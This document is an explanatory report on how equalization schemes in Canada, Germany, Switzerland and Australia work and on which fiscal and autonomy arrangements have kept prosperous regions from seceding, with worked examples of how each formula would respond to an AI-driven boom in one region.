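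The state of the economy and the national government's response help explain the difference. Support for independence doubled in Catalonia during a recession in which the government rejected the region's main demand, a fiscal pact like the Basque one. Belgium granted autonomy before demands for independence became widespread, although the N-VA still became the country's largest party after five reforms. The comparison cannot show that refusal caused the escalation, because governments also tend to refuse the largest demands. Spain had already granted Catalonia considerable autonomy before 2012, and the pact would have cost Spain far more than the Basque one because Catalonia's economy is about three times as large.

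In both countries that broke up, people also disagreed about who should control the national government. Serbia's leaders were taking over Yugoslavia's federal institutions, and Singapore's governing party was competing with UMNO for control of the Malaysian government. Changing the transfers would not have settled either dispute. In Spain, Belgium, Italy and Canada, politicians from the complaining regions could win power or influence in the national government without threatening anyone's safety, as De Wever did in Belgium and Salvini did in Italy.

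## How do equalization schemes decide who pays and who receives?

Canada, Germany and Switzerland all compare regions by fiscal capacity, but they differ in who covers the gaps, how much of each gap they close, and how soon payments change after a boom. Bavaria's government gave up €11.7 billion under the German scheme in 2025. In Switzerland, eight rich cantons and the federal government both pay in. Alberta's provincial government pays nothing into Canada's scheme, although Albertans voted in 2021 to take equalization out of the constitution.

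### Canada

The Canadian federal government pays provinces whose fiscal capacity is below average. As the Government of Canada's *Equalization Program* explains, officials look at personal income taxes, business taxes, consumption taxes, property taxes and natural resource revenue. Each tax has a base, meaning the amount it applies to, such as total income or the value of houses. For each tax, officials multiply the average tax rate by the gap between the average base per head and the province's own. They add up the results to get the province's payment per head.

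Suppose a province has low incomes but expensive houses:

| Tax | Average base per head | Province's base | Average rate | Payment per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income | $40,000 | $34,000 | 10% | $600 |
| Business profit | $6,000 | $5,000 | 10% | $100 |
| Consumption | $25,000 | $24,000 | 8% | $80 |
| Property | $150,000 | $160,000 | 1% | −$100 |
| Total | | | | $680 |

With a million residents, the province receives $680 million and can spend it as it likes. Its own tax rates don't enter the calculation, so it would receive the same amount if it halved its income tax.

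For natural resources, officials use the revenue that a province actually collects. They count either half of it or none, whichever is better for the province, as *Canada's Equalization Payments* (2026) notes. Suppose this province collects $2,000 per head in oil royalties and the average is $800. Counting half would cut its payment by $600, so officials count none and the payment stays at $680.

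A separate cap then prevents any payment from lifting a province above one that receives nothing, counting all resource revenue. With its royalties, this province could raise $9,420 per head. If the poorest province that receives nothing could raise $9,700, the payment would fall to $280 per head. Newfoundland and Labrador, which has offshore oil, sued the federal government in 2024, arguing that the scheme fails to achieve its constitutional purpose.

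Canada's total equalization payments must also grow in line with a three-year average of national economic growth. The federal government introduced this rule in 2009 to hold down costs while the gaps between provinces were widening. Those gaps began to narrow around 2015, and since then the rule has acted as a floor. It added $10.5 billion to payments between 2018–19 and 2026–27, according to a study summarized by Municipal InfoNet (2026). Payments for 2026–27 total $27.2 billion, of which Quebec receives $13.9 billion, according to The Deep Dive's *Quebec Gets $13.9B in Federal Transfers While Charging Half Ontario's Electricity Rates*. Seven of the ten provinces qualify, as National Bank of Canada's *Market View* (2025) reports.

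If Albertans supply 15% of federal revenue, their federal taxes cover about $4.1 billion of the $27.2 billion in equalization payments. Ending the scheme would not bring that money to Alberta's government, and it would cut Albertans' taxes only if the federal government passed on the saving.

### Germany

Until 2019, Germany's richer states paid poorer ones directly from their own budgets. A reform that took effect in 2020 moved equalization into the division of value-added tax (VAT) revenue, which the federal government shares with the states and municipalities. The federal government's report on 2025, Bundesregierung (2026), shows how this works.

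The states' share of VAT was €151.5 billion, or €1,815 per resident, and each state starts with an amount based on its population. Officials measure each state's fiscal capacity by adding its VAT to its other taxes and 75% of its municipalities' tax revenue. They compare the result with what the state would have if its capacity were average. A state above that level loses 63% of the difference from its VAT, and a state below it gains 63%.

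Bavaria's fiscal capacity was €95.9 billion, against €77.3 billion for an average state of its size. It gave up 63% of the €18.5 billion difference, or €11.7 billion. Baden-Württemberg and Hesse gave up €4.0 billion each and Hamburg €0.3 billion, while the other twelve states received money. The federal government then spent €8.8 billion to cover 80% of any remaining shortfall below 99.75% of the average.

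| Capacity as % of average, 2025 | Before | After VAT adjustment | After federal grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria | 123.9 | 108.9 | 108.9 |
| Hesse | 117.3 | 106.4 | 106.4 |
| Berlin | 77.0 | 91.5 | 98.1 |
| Thuringia | 71.3 | 89.4 | 97.7 |
| Bremen | 70.8 | 89.2 | 97.6 |

Neither step can change the states' ranking, but the smaller federal grants for poor municipalities and for states with little research funding can move a poor state past a richer one.

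Hamburg collects more state tax per head than Bavaria but gives up far less, because the law counts each resident of the three city-states as 1.35 people. The weighting allows for the higher costs of a large city. Without it, Hamburg would have given up about €2.5 billion in 2025 instead of €0.3 billion. An AI hub that was its own state could gain a good deal from such a rule, but a hub inside a larger state would get nothing.

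### Bavaria's constitutional complaint

The reform ended direct payments between states, but the transfer is still easy to see. Bavaria's finance minister, Albert Füracker, says the state pays almost €1 billion a month, enough to employ nearly 150,000 teachers. According to Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Füracker* (2026), Bavaria has paid almost €140 billion since equalization began and received €3.4 billion, all by the early 1990s.

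Bavaria agreed to the reform in 2016 along with every other state, but in July 2023 it asked the Federal Constitutional Court to review the law. The court said in March 2026 that it planned to rule that year, but the case was still pending in mid-September. At that time, ntv's *SPD will 50-Prozent-Deckel für Bayerns Länderfinanzausgleich* (2026) reported that the Social Democrats wanted a 50% cap for Bavaria. If the cap means that no state should supply more than half of the total, it would have saved Bavaria about €1.7 billion in 2025.

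The federal government has offered a smaller concession in a law that the upper house approved on 10 July 2026. The law reduces the paying states' contributions by €400 million a year from 2026 to 2029, and the federal government makes up the loss to the recipients. Bavaria expects to gain about €200 million a year, or 2% of what it gives up. *Söder nennt Länderfinanzausgleich Mist und droht mit Kündigung* (2026) reported that in October Bavaria's premier, Markus Söder, called the whole scheme "Mist" (rubbish) and threatened to have it reorganized. Bavaria could legally try this with two other states from 2031, when any three states can together demand new negotiations. The present rules then lapse if parliament has not replaced them within five years.

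In 1999 the court ruled that parliament must set general standards for sharing money before it knows which states will gain, as Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Länder und ihrer Kommunen* (2026) explains. The judges wanted to limit the influence of each state's self-interest. A country that expects AI income to concentrate in some regions has the same reason to settle its formula early.

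### Switzerland

Swiss officials measure the incomes, wealth and company profits that each canton could tax. The constitution guarantees that every canton has at least 86.5% of average resources after equalization. Rich cantons pay about 40% of the cost of helping poorer ones, and the federal government pays the rest. The federal government also funds separate grants for mountain areas and cities, so it paid CHF 4.2 billion of the CHF 6.2 billion total in 2025 (The Swiss Times, *Zug will have to pay the most into the financial equalization*, 2024).

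Switzerland's fiscal equalization payments will total CHF 6.9 billion in 2027, up CHF 527 million from 2026, according to the Federal Finance Administration's *Fiscal equalization*. Le News' *Switzerland's hidden redistribution machine gets bigger* (2026) attributes about three fifths of the increase to wider gaps between cantons and reports that measured capacity grew most in Zug, a canton known for its low taxes. Zug will pay CHF 529 million and Geneva CHF 497 million, according to Swissinfo's *Bern remains ‘winner’ in cantonal compensation scheme*. Zug has only about 135,000 residents, so it will pay roughly CHF 3,900 per resident.

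Since 2024, Switzerland has applied an international minimum tax of 15% to the profits of very large companies. Zug's usual rate is about 12%, so such a company with CHF 100 million of profit there now pays about CHF 3 million extra. The canton keeps three quarters of this and the federal government gets the rest. Zug gains revenue, but its low rate no longer attracts these companies as strongly.

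Zug's share of the new tax counts toward its capacity, so it will eventually raise what the canton pays to other cantons. The newest tax year in the 2027 calculation is 2023, according to the canton's letter *Finanzausgleich 2027 zwischen Bund und Kantonen* (Kanton Zug, 2026), so revenue from 2024 will first affect payments in 2028.

### How much extra revenue a region keeps

A region's retention rate is the share of its own extra revenue that it keeps after equalization. Suppose Bavaria collects an extra €100 in state taxes. Its capacity rises by €100. The average also rises, and because Bavaria has about 15.5% of the weighted population, the figure for an average state of its size goes up by €15.50. The gap between Bavaria's capacity and that figure therefore widens by €84.50. Bavaria gives up 63% of that, or €53, and keeps €47.

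Rhineland-Palatinate, a state slightly below the average, keeps only €12 of an extra €100, because the VAT it receives from other states falls by €60 and its federal grant falls by €28.

The same calculation gives these results elsewhere:

| Region | Kept from 100 of extra revenue |
|---|---|
| Alberta | 100 |
| Bavaria | 47 |
| Quebec | 22 |
| Rhineland-Palatinate | 12 |
| A small Swiss canton on the 86.5% guarantee | About 1 |

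Alberta keeps all of its extra revenue because it has no equalization payment to lose. Quebec keeps 22% because it has about 22% of Canada's people, so its own growth also raises the national average used to calculate its payment. This figure leaves out the rule on total payments.

These rates apply when a region's tax base grows. If a region raises a tax rate instead, it keeps nearly all the extra money, because the formulas use average rates. German states can do this for only a few taxes, since the federal parliament sets income and company tax rates.

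Income tax revenue leaves a region through both the federal share and equalization. When Bavarians pay an extra €100 of income tax, the federal government takes €42.50, the state €42.50 and the municipalities €15. After equalization the state has about €14 left, so Bavaria's public budgets keep about €29 of the €100. Some of the rest comes back to Bavaria as federal spending.

### Whether low retention weakens effort

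A government that keeps little of its extra revenue has less reason to collect it. German states employ tax inspectors and pay their wages. If an inspector costs €80,000 a year and brings in €300,000 for the state, Bavaria keeps €141,000 of that and comes out ahead. Rhineland-Palatinate keeps €36,000 and loses money by hiring the same person, although the country as a whole gains.

The economists Christian Baretti, Bernd Huber and Karl Lichtblau found evidence in 2002 that German states collected less tax when equalization took more of each extra mark. But the states that keep less of each extra mark are also poorer, so it is hard to separate the effect of the formula from other causes of weak revenue.

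Low retention can also push tax rates up. The Canadian economist Michael Smart showed why in 1998. A region that raises its tax rate may drive some business away, but equalization then compensates it for the smaller base. Thiess Büttner tested the idea in Baden-Württemberg and reported in 2006 that municipalities set higher business tax rates when equalization took more of any growth in their base. Low retention therefore makes a growing base less valuable to governments and reduces the revenue they lose when higher rates drive business away.

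Germany tries to strengthen states' incentive to increase tax revenue by leaving 12% of any above-average growth in a state's tax revenue per head out of its equalization calculation. In 2025 this lowered Bavaria's counted revenue by €224 million, which reduced the amount the state gave up by only about €120 million, or 1%.

The premium's history suggests that a region's tax base can grow even if the region keeps little of the extra revenue. The finance ministry's *Der bundesstaatliche Finanzausgleich im Jahr 2025* (2026) shows that eastern states have qualified for the premium most often since 2005. Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania qualified 17 times and Bavaria 12. The eastern states keep some of the smallest shares of their extra revenue, but they started from a very low level and had more room to catch up. Bavaria received equalization money for decades before it became the largest payer.

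Governments also have reasons to want growth that equalization formulas don't remove. When a company opens a factory, residents get jobs and wages, and politicians get the credit, even if most of the extra tax leaves the region. That weakens rich regions' argument that equalization keeps poor ones dependent. In *Die Zentralschweizer Nehmerkantone haben die Chancen durch den Finanzausgleich gepackt* (Cecchet 2024), Zug's finance director, Heinz Tännler, said he wanted other cantons to use their potential and rely less on the scheme. According to the interview's headline, the receiving cantons of central Switzerland have done so.

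The formula can also miss some of a region's wealth. In Quebec, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month pays about $80, compared with $151 in Ontario. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank that favours free markets, argues that the formula counts too little of Quebec's hydroelectric wealth. Cheap power benefits residents directly and leaves less public revenue for officials to count. But low electricity prices are also popular in their own right, so equalization is unlikely to be the only reason for them.

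If officials measured the tax base properly, a region that exempted data centres' servers from sales tax would bear the cost itself, because the equalization formula would still count the purchases at the average tax rate.

### If one region's tax base doubled

The three-region example shows how each formula would respond to an AI boom. The regions' fiscal capacities start at 15, 10 and 5 per head. The boom doubles the richest region's capacity to 30 and raises the average from 10 to 15. For the richest region, the table counts both what its government pays and what its residents pay through federal taxes.

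| Per head, before → after | Paid by richest region's government | Total cost to its residents | Poorest region's capacity after equalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada without the limit on total payments | 0 → 0 | 2.5 → 10 | 10 → 15 |
| Canada with the limit | 0 → 0 | 2.5 → 5 | 10 → 11.3 |
| Germany | 3.2 → 9.5 | 3.9 → 12.4 | 9.6 → 14.2 |
| Switzerland | 1.5 → 4.4 | 2.6 → 8.8 | 8.7 → 13.0 |

The Canadian limit matters most in a boom like this. Bringing both poorer regions up to the new average would require three times as much money as before, but total payments can grow only as fast as national income, which has grown by half. The hub's residents keep more, and the poorer regions fall well behind the average.

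The German formula responds more closely to a boom, but it could run into a practical problem. Germany deducts a rich state's contribution from its share of VAT, and Bavaria's whole share was €24 billion in 2025. If state and local tax revenue doubled in Bavaria while other states' revenue stayed the same, Bavaria would have to give up about €50 billion a year. The deduction would use up its VAT share once Bavarian tax revenue had grown by about a third. Beyond that point, Bavaria would have to pay other states out of its own taxes, which is the arrangement the reform was meant to replace.

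The schemes also respond at different speeds. Germany calculates payments during the payment year from provisional figures, as BMF's *Erste Verordnung zur Durchführung des Finanzausgleichsgesetzes im Ausgleichsjahr 2026* (2026) sets out. Bavaria gave up €1.9 billion more to equalization in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because its inheritance tax revenue rose from €2.7 billion to €6.6 billion. Canada uses a three-year average that ends two years before the payment year, with half the weight on the latest year. Switzerland also averages three years, but the latest is four years before the payment year.

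Suppose a region's tax base doubles in 2027, stays there for three years and falls back in 2030. This table gives the share of the full adjustment that applies in each year:

| Year | Germany | Canada | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2028 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2029 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 2030 | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| 2031 | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| 2032 | 0% | 50% | 67% |
| 2033 | 0% | 25% | 100% |
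| 2034 | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| 2035 | 0% | 0% | 33% |

If the boom lasted, each column would stay at 100% once it got there, and a Swiss canton would have four years of higher revenue before it paid anything more. If the boom ended in a crash, the delay would mean that the canton made its largest payment in 2033, four years after its last good year, and it would need savings from the boom to cover it. In Canada, the delay would mean that a province that used to receive equalization lost payments in 2031 because of income it no longer had, and did not get them back in full until 2034.

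## Which arrangements have kept prosperous regions in?

Few federations have faced a prosperous region that wanted to leave, so nobody can test statistically which arrangement works best. Countries also choose their own arrangements, and those whose regions already trust each other can share more money. Germany and Australia might have held together under any scheme, because most Bavarians and Western Australians also think of themselves as Germans or Australians. The most informative cases are places where people had voted or fought to leave, or where a government changed the rules for one region.

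### Western Australia's vote to leave

Western Australia now has the strongest finances of any Australian state, but when it voted to secede in 1933 it was one of the weaker ones. Its farmers and miners sold their output at world prices but bought machinery from tariff-protected factories in the east. From 1910 the national government had paid special grants to Western Australia, Tasmania and South Australia. It often set the amounts ad hoc and the states disputed them, as the Commonwealth Grants Commission (2023) recounts in its own history.

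On 8 April 1933, 66% of Western Australian voters chose to leave Australia (138,653 to 70,706), according to Surf Wiki's *1933 Western Australian secession referendum*. The same day, they voted out the state government that had called the referendum. Seven weeks later, the Australian Parliament's *Commonwealth Grants Commission Act 1933* created a permanent three-member body to advise on grants. The economist Saul Eslake's *GST sharing changes will make WA even richer* (2021) presents the Commission as a response to the vote. The Commission's own history also mentions the Depression and older quarrels over grants.

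The new body did not end the secession movement at once. In 1935 a senator warned that Western Australia was still heading towards secession (Historic Hansard, 1935). That year a British parliamentary committee refused to receive the state's petition for independence because Australia's national government had not asked for the change. Then the economy recovered and war broke out. The grants probably helped, but nobody can separate their effect from that of these other events. Western Australia also wanted more help from the national government in 1933, whereas a prosperous region usually wants to pay less.

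### An independent commission

For its first 45 years the Grants Commission dealt mainly with weak states that applied for help. In 1978 it began advising on how to divide a pool of money among all the states, so a larger share for one state left less for the others. Since 2000 the pool has been the revenue from the goods and services tax (GST), a national sales tax.

The Commission estimates each state's fiscal capacity and what it would need to spend to provide average services. It expresses the result as a "relativity", the state's GST per person as a fraction of the national average. If the GST raises A$3,000 per person, a state with a relativity of 1.2 receives A$3,600 per resident and a state with a relativity of 0.75 receives A$2,250. The Commission has about 35 staff, updates its estimates every year and reviews its methods every five years.

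A body like Australia's Grants Commission gives everyone the same starting figures. Australian politicians mostly argue about how much of the measured gap between states the country should close, while Spanish politicians can choose among six official estimates of Catalonia's net contribution in a single year. The Productivity Commission's *GST distribution reforms* (2026), an interim report by the national government's economic adviser, concludes that the Grants Commission does its main job soundly.

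But the Grants Commission only advises. After the mining boom, its estimates did not persuade Western Australians that their share was fair, and in 2018 the national parliament overrode the formula.

### A guaranteed floor

The boom began in the early 2000s and made Western Australia the state with the highest fiscal capacity. After the boom ended, its GST share fell below 30 cents for each dollar it would have received under an equal split, according to the broadcaster SBS. As in Canada, payments depend on a three-year average of past figures, so the state lost GST because of iron ore revenue it no longer had. The national government paid it A$1.2 billion to offset part of the loss.

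Western Australia also complained about how the formula treats mining. A region that raises a tax rate usually keeps nearly all the extra money, because equalization formulas use average rates. But when one state has almost the whole tax base, its own rate largely determines the average. If Western Australia raises an extra A$100 million by increasing its iron ore royalty rate, the formula treats nearly all of it as extra capacity. The state has about 11% of Australia's people, so it keeps about A$11 million. The Productivity Commission calls this a dominant-state effect and accepts that it is a real problem. The example fits the state government's claim, in *GST Reforms WA*, that other states receive almost 90% of its iron ore and lithium royalties, while it gets none of their revenue from gambling machines.

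The 2018 law had three parts:

- No state may receive less GST per person than the stronger of New South Wales and Victoria. The government phased in this benchmark over six years.
- No state's relativity may fall below 0.70 from 2022–23, or below 0.75 from 2024–25.
- The national government adds money to the pool every year, starting at A$600 million in 2021–22 and rising to A$850 million in 2024–25, with later increases in line with the GST.

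Every state except Western Australia opposed the law, but the national parliament did not need their consent. The government therefore promised the others that they would be no worse off than under the old system. It expected this guarantee to cost nothing, because it thought the iron ore boom would fade and Western Australia's share would recover on its own. Iron ore stayed profitable, and the cost by 2024–25 was more than four times the forecast:

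| To 2024–25 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the national budget | About A$5 billion | Almost A$23 billion |
| Gain for Western Australia | A$3.9 billion | Most of the A$23 billion |
| Gain for the other states | A$1.1 billion | None |

Western Australia's extra GST comes out of the common pool, which reduces the other states' shares. The national government compensates them from its own budget, so taxpayers across the country, including Western Australians, bear the cost. This compensation guarantee now costs about A$6 billion a year and could cost A$12 billion if iron ore prices or production rose. It expires in 2029–30, after which the other states would bear the cost. South Australia's treasurer, Tom Koutsantonis, has attacked the law for benefiting only one state, and InDaily's *Kouts backs tearing up GST ‘dog of a deal’* (2026) puts the total cost at A$60 billion by the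 end of the decade.

In 2024–25 Western Australia received enough GST to meet 113% of its assessed needs, while the other states received enough to meet 98% of theirs before compensation. Raising all of them to Western Australia's level would have taken another A$47 billion, or about A$1,900 for each of their residents.

The benchmark can also produce odd results, according to the report's executive summary (reprinted in Fremantle Shipping News, 2026). If a bushfire raises New South Wales's costs, that state receives more GST, and Western Australia may receive more too without having had a fire. The benchmark now gives Western Australia more than the 0.75 floor would, so the floor has no effect in practice.

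Supporters of the law stress how much Western Australia still gives up. Mathias Cormann, who was finance minister when the law passed, writes in *Unwinding the 2018 GST reforms would take Australia backwards* that no other state's share has ever fallen below about 80 cents in the dollar, so Western Australia contributes more than any other state has, even at 75 cents. The Productivity Commission found little evidence for another argument for the law, that the old formula had discouraged states from developing their economies.

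The Productivity Commission's first choice is to return to the old system and let the treasurer order corrections for dominant-state effects. Its second choice is to return to the old system and pay affected states openly from the national budget. If the government wants to change as little as possible, the Commission recommends abolishing the benchmark, keeping the 0.75 floor and making the compensation for other states permanent. The final report is due by 31 December 2026.

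The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has already promised not to change Western Australia's deal. *The Australian GST* (Rovinsky, 2026) reports that the state's premier called the commissioners "east coast clowns" and that Victoria, Queensland and Tasmania objected to the deal. The New South Wales treasurer, Daniel Mookhey, told the inquiry that a powerhouse economy does not need a privileged place in the federation, according to The Queenslander's *GST revolt continues with treasurer's 'privilege' claim* (2026).

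Western Australia had no serious secession movement in 2018, so the GST floor cannot be the reason it stayed in the country. The state's influence came from elections. Grattan (2026), in *Pragmatism holds Albanese to bad GST carve up*, points out that Labor holds 11 of the state's 16 seats in the lower house and that the Liberals, who made the deal, need to win some of them back. The deal is worth about A$6 billion a year to the state, or roughly A$2,000 per resident, and its opponents live in states where GST shares decide fewer votes.

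A later majority can also repeal a floor written into an ordinary law. Economists call this a commitment problem, and *Partial Decentralization as a Way to Avoid Secessionist Conflict* (Flamand, 2014) describes how it affects promises made to keep a region in a country. Once the region has agreed to stay, the majority may no longer want to pay. Giving the region power over its own taxes is harder to undo, which is one reason separatists usually ask for powers and not just money.

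### Three bargains with a single region

The Basque Country's three provinces collect almost all taxes themselves and pay Spain's central government an agreed sum, the *cupo*. This payment covers the region's share of national functions that the Basque government does not carry out, such as defence and foreign affairs. That share has been 6.24% since 1981, when Spain restored the arrangement, which Franco had abolished in two of the provinces. The two governments renew the terms about every five years, and Spain's constitution protects the historic rights behind the arrangement.

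In the three-region example, suppose the national government spends 6 of its 30 per head on national functions and the other 24 on services such as schools and hospitals. Under a Basque-style deal, the richest region keeps its own taxes and pays half the cost of the national functions, because it had half of national income before the boom. It pays 9 per head of its own population, and this payment does not change when its income doubles.

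| Money for services, per head | Richest region | Other two regions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the boom, ordinary budget | 24 | 24 |
| Before the boom, Basque-style deal | 36 | 18 |
| After the boom, ordinary budget | 39 | 39 |
| After the boom, Basque-style deal | 81 | 18 |

After the boom, the richest region has more than four times as much to spend on services as the other regions, which gain nothing from its growth. Spain can afford its arrangement with the Basque Country because the Basque economy is only about 6% of Spain's. If a country's main source of growth were a region with the same deal, the country would lose most of the revenue from that growth.

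The deal also did not bring peace quickly. The separatist group ETA killed more than 800 people, most of them after Basque voters approved their autonomy statute in 1979, and it gave up violence only in 2011. In the 2024 regional election, the pro-independence party EH Bildu won as many seats as the governing Basque Nationalist Party, but surveys show that only about a fifth to a quarter of Basques want independence. Because Basques already control nearly all their taxes, they would gain less financially from leaving than Catalans might.

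Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra in Indonesia, allows a sharper comparison because the government made nearly the same financial offer there twice. Oil companies found a giant gas field in Aceh in 1971. The separatist Free Aceh Movement took up arms in 1976, complaining that Jakarta took the gas money while most people in Aceh stayed poor. In 2001 Indonesia offered the province 70% of its oil and gas revenue for eight years. The war continued, and in 2003 the government declared martial law.

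In August 2005 the two sides signed a peace agreement in Helsinki that again gave Aceh 70%, now without a time limit. It also let the Acehnese form local parties, which Indonesian law forbade elsewhere, offered an amnesty and brought in foreign monitors. The rebels gave up their demand for independence, and one of their leaders won the governorship in 2006. The peace has held for more than twenty years.

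Money alone therefore did not end the war. The army had weakened the rebels by 2005, and the tsunami of December 2004 had killed about 170,000 people in the province. The political terms were also better. *Natural-Resource Rents and Internal Conflicts* gives a reason such terms could matter, since decentralization can give a region a say in decisions about resource income as well as a share of it. The gas had nearly run out by 2005, and exports ended in 2014. Jakarta has paid Aceh much more through a separate fund, which the 2006 law on the province's government set up to run until 2027.

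Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven United Arab Emirates, has stayed in the country even though it has long supplied most of the emirates' contributions to the federal budget. The constitution requires these contributions, but each emirate owns the oil beneath its own territory, and Abu Dhabi has about 95% of the total.

Abu Dhabi also has much of the power. Its ruler has always been the country's president, and the council of rulers needs the agreement of both Abu Dhabi and Dubai to decide important matters. In 1976 the president, Sheikh Zayed, threatened to step down because other emirates resisted a stronger federation, and they then agreed that only the federal government could raise armed forces. Singapore had a much worse bargain in Malaysia, where it paid a great deal but had few seats in parliament.

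The Emirati example has limited value for democracies. The ruling families made the bargain, and voters have had no chance to reject it. The emirates were small and feared their larger neighbours when Britain withdrew in 1971. Bahrain and Qatar took part in the early negotiations but chose independence, so the federation includes only emirates whose rulers wanted to join.

### Does autonomy calm separatism?

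In theory, autonomy should make fewer people want to leave, because it gives a region some of what it would gain from independence. But it also gives the region a parliament, officials and a budget that separatists can use to pursue secession. The Catalan government, for example, organized the 2017 independence referendum.

Brancati (2006), in *Decentralization*, found that autonomy directly reduced ethnic conflict and secessionism in thirty democracies between 1985 and 2000 by bringing government closer to people and giving them more ways to take part in it. But autonomy also indirectly increased both by encouraging regional parties, which strengthened regional identities, passed laws that favoured some groups over others, and organized supporters for conflict. The overall effect in each country depends on how much these parties grow.

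How regional parties use their power also matters. The Christian Social Union, which stands for election only in Bavaria, has governed the state for decades. It is permanently allied with Germany's Christian Democrats, so its politicians regularly become federal ministers and have good reasons to want the federation to work.

Large income gaps between regions may make autonomy more dangerous. Bakke and Wibbels (2006), in *Diversity, Disparity, and Civil Conflict in Federal States*, studied 22 federal countries from 1978 to 2000. According to Flamand's summary, they found that giving regions more control over taxes and spending made conflict more likely where regional incomes differed widely. A likely reason is that regions that pay for their own services can provide only what their tax bases support, so poorer ones fall behind. A boom in one region would widen these income gaps.

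Conflict can come from poor regions as well as rich ones. *Inequality and Conflict in Federations*, by Deiwiks, Cederman and Gleditsch, covers 31 federal countries from 1991 to 2005. In very unequal federations, regions with incomes well above or well below the average were more likely to have secessionist conflicts than those in between.

All these comparisons are complicated by governments' tendency to offer autonomy where they already expect trouble. Jason Sorens found in 2004 that regions with secessionist parties were more likely to receive it. Autonomy can therefore look harmful in the data because it often goes to regions where separatism is already a threat. Later studies tried to correct for this by isolating the part of autonomy that did not result from the threat of conflict. *How to design decentralisation to curb secessionist pressures* (Cerniglia, Longaretti and Zanardi, 2021)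 reports that two such studies found a clear calming effect only after this correction. The correction is hard to do well, because almost everything that leads a government to grant autonomy could also affect separatism.

Other results are weaker. Sorens found that more autonomy had little effect on votes for secessionist parties in 15 regions. In *Is Decentralization "Glue" or "Solvent" for National Unity* (2010), Bird, Vaillancourt and Roy-César found no general answer to whether decentralization holds countries together or pulls them apart. They listed 34 countries with a secessionist or autonomist movement, half of which had a current or recent armed conflict, and looked closely at Spain, Belgium, the United Kingdom and Canada.

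The evidence suggests that autonomy more likely than not reduces separatism on average, especially where it is granted before any violence. But the average covers cases as different as Switzerland and Yugoslavia, and most of the conflicts in these studies involved ethnic minorities. None of the studies estimates the effect separately for rich regions that share the national identity, such as California.

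### Special deals and the demand to match them

A government that grants autonomy can give the same powers to every region or negotiate with each region that asks. Cerniglia and colleagues conclude from a model of a country with three regions that separate negotiations are more likely to prevent secession. A uniform reform gives new responsibilities even to regions that do not want them. Canada's federal government lets provinces opt out of some national programmes and take the money instead, but only Quebec has done so extensively.

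Spain, an example Cerniglia and colleagues use, also shows why a special deal may not last. Catalonia, the Basque Country, Navarre and Galicia gained autonomy first, after the 1978 constitution. The other regions negotiated similar powers during the 1980s and early 1990s. The first four then asked for more to remain distinct, and in Catalonia this ended in the 2017 declaration of independence. The Basque tax arrangement has kept its special status partly because the central government has refused to extend it to Catalonia.

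Special deals also reward a region for being difficult. In 2017 the Spanish government needed the Basque Nationalist Party's five votes to pass its budget. It agreed that it had overcharged the Basque Country in earlier years and returned €1.4 billion. *Managing Fiscal Conflicts* warns that grants meant to settle disputes can encourage regional governments to hold out for better terms, which may make disputes worse over time.

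Compensating a region that threatens to leave can also mean transferring money from poorer people to richer ones. Le Breton and Weber's argument for partial compensation avoids this problem only because everyone in their model has the same income. Flamand argues that autonomy achieves much the same transfer more discreetly, since a rich region that controls more of its own taxes automatically pays less to poorer ones.

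### Regular renegotiation

The political scientist André Lecours thinks separatism depends more on whether a region's autonomy keeps changing than on how much autonomy it has. His *Nationalism, Secessionism, and Autonomy* (2021) compares two pairs of regions. In Catalonia and Scotland, autonomy stayed mostly fixed in the years before separatism surged in the early 2010s. In Flanders and South Tyrol, a mainly German-speaking province in northern Italy, governments kept adjusting autonomy, and separatism stayed weak. Lecours explains in Eurac Research's *Secessionism and Autonomy* that he designed the comparison to find something Flanders and South Tyrol shared but Catalonia and Scotland lacked.

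Catalonia's history partly supports him. Most Catalan nationalists were content to bargain while Madrid kept improving the region's financing, and support for independence surged after the court ruled on the statute and Rajoy refused a fiscal pact. People who expect further negotiations have less reason to risk leaving.

But other differences between the four regions could explain the result. Dutch speakers are about 60% of Belgians, so Flemish politicians can win control of the national government, while Catalans and Scots cannot do so on their own. South Tyrol keeps about nine tenths of most taxes raised there, the share Veneto's president asked for and did not get. South Tyroleans may be content with that amount, whether or not the terms keep changing. Whether an arrangement counts as fixed is also a matter of judgement, since Catalonia received a new statute in 2006 and Scotland's parliament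 gained tax powers in 2012.

Renegotiation can go wrong too. Belgium's repeated reforms did not stop the Flemish nationalists from becoming the country's largest party. If powers only ever move to the regions, the centre eventually has little left to offer. In Flamand's model, autonomy that the government can never take back cannot keep the peace, because a region risks less by fighting for independence if it keeps its autonomy even when it loses. Catalonia's autonomy was not irreversible in this sense, since Spain was able to suspend it in 2017.

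A fixed timetable avoids some of the bargaining that comes with open-ended talks. Australia reviews its equalization methods every five years whether or not any state has complained, and the Basque payment follows a similar cycle. Bavaria, which cannot demand new negotiations until 2031, has gone to court instead. A scheduled review gives a region a date to wait for, though governments may still fail to agree.

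### Funding transfers through the centre

Taxpayers notice equalization even when governments fund it from the national budget to make it less visible, as Alberta's referendum on equalization and Bavaria's court case showed. Western Australia's government never sent money directly to other states, but its politicians could campaign on a simple figure, the relativity published by the Grants Commission.

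The more reliable advantage of central funding is that a region cannot withhold money it never collects. Slovenia could cut its payments to Yugoslavia, and Singapore could hold back its loan to Malaysia's poorer states, because both governments controlled the money until they paid it. Albertans pay federal income tax directly to Ottawa, so a premier who wanted to stop it would have to persuade the federal parliament or take the province out of Canada.

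## Would AI hubs push for autonomy?

Company hubs and compute hubs would have different reasons to want autonomy. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, pays much more federal tax than it gets back in federal spending. A region with many data centres supplies the land, power and water for AI but may collect little of the tax on it.

### How much California pays

Estimates of California's net contribution vary widely. Gale and West (2025) put it at $78 billion a year in *The war over federalism*, a Brookings Institution commentary. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government statistics, put it at $275.6 billion for the 2024 fiscal year in *Which states contribute the most and least to federal revenue?* Its figure for 2025 is about $190 billion, as Marsden (2026) reports in *Map reveals States paying billions more to Washington than they get back*. By Holland and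 Schumacher's count, California received about $13 billion more than it paid in 2023, or $342 per resident.

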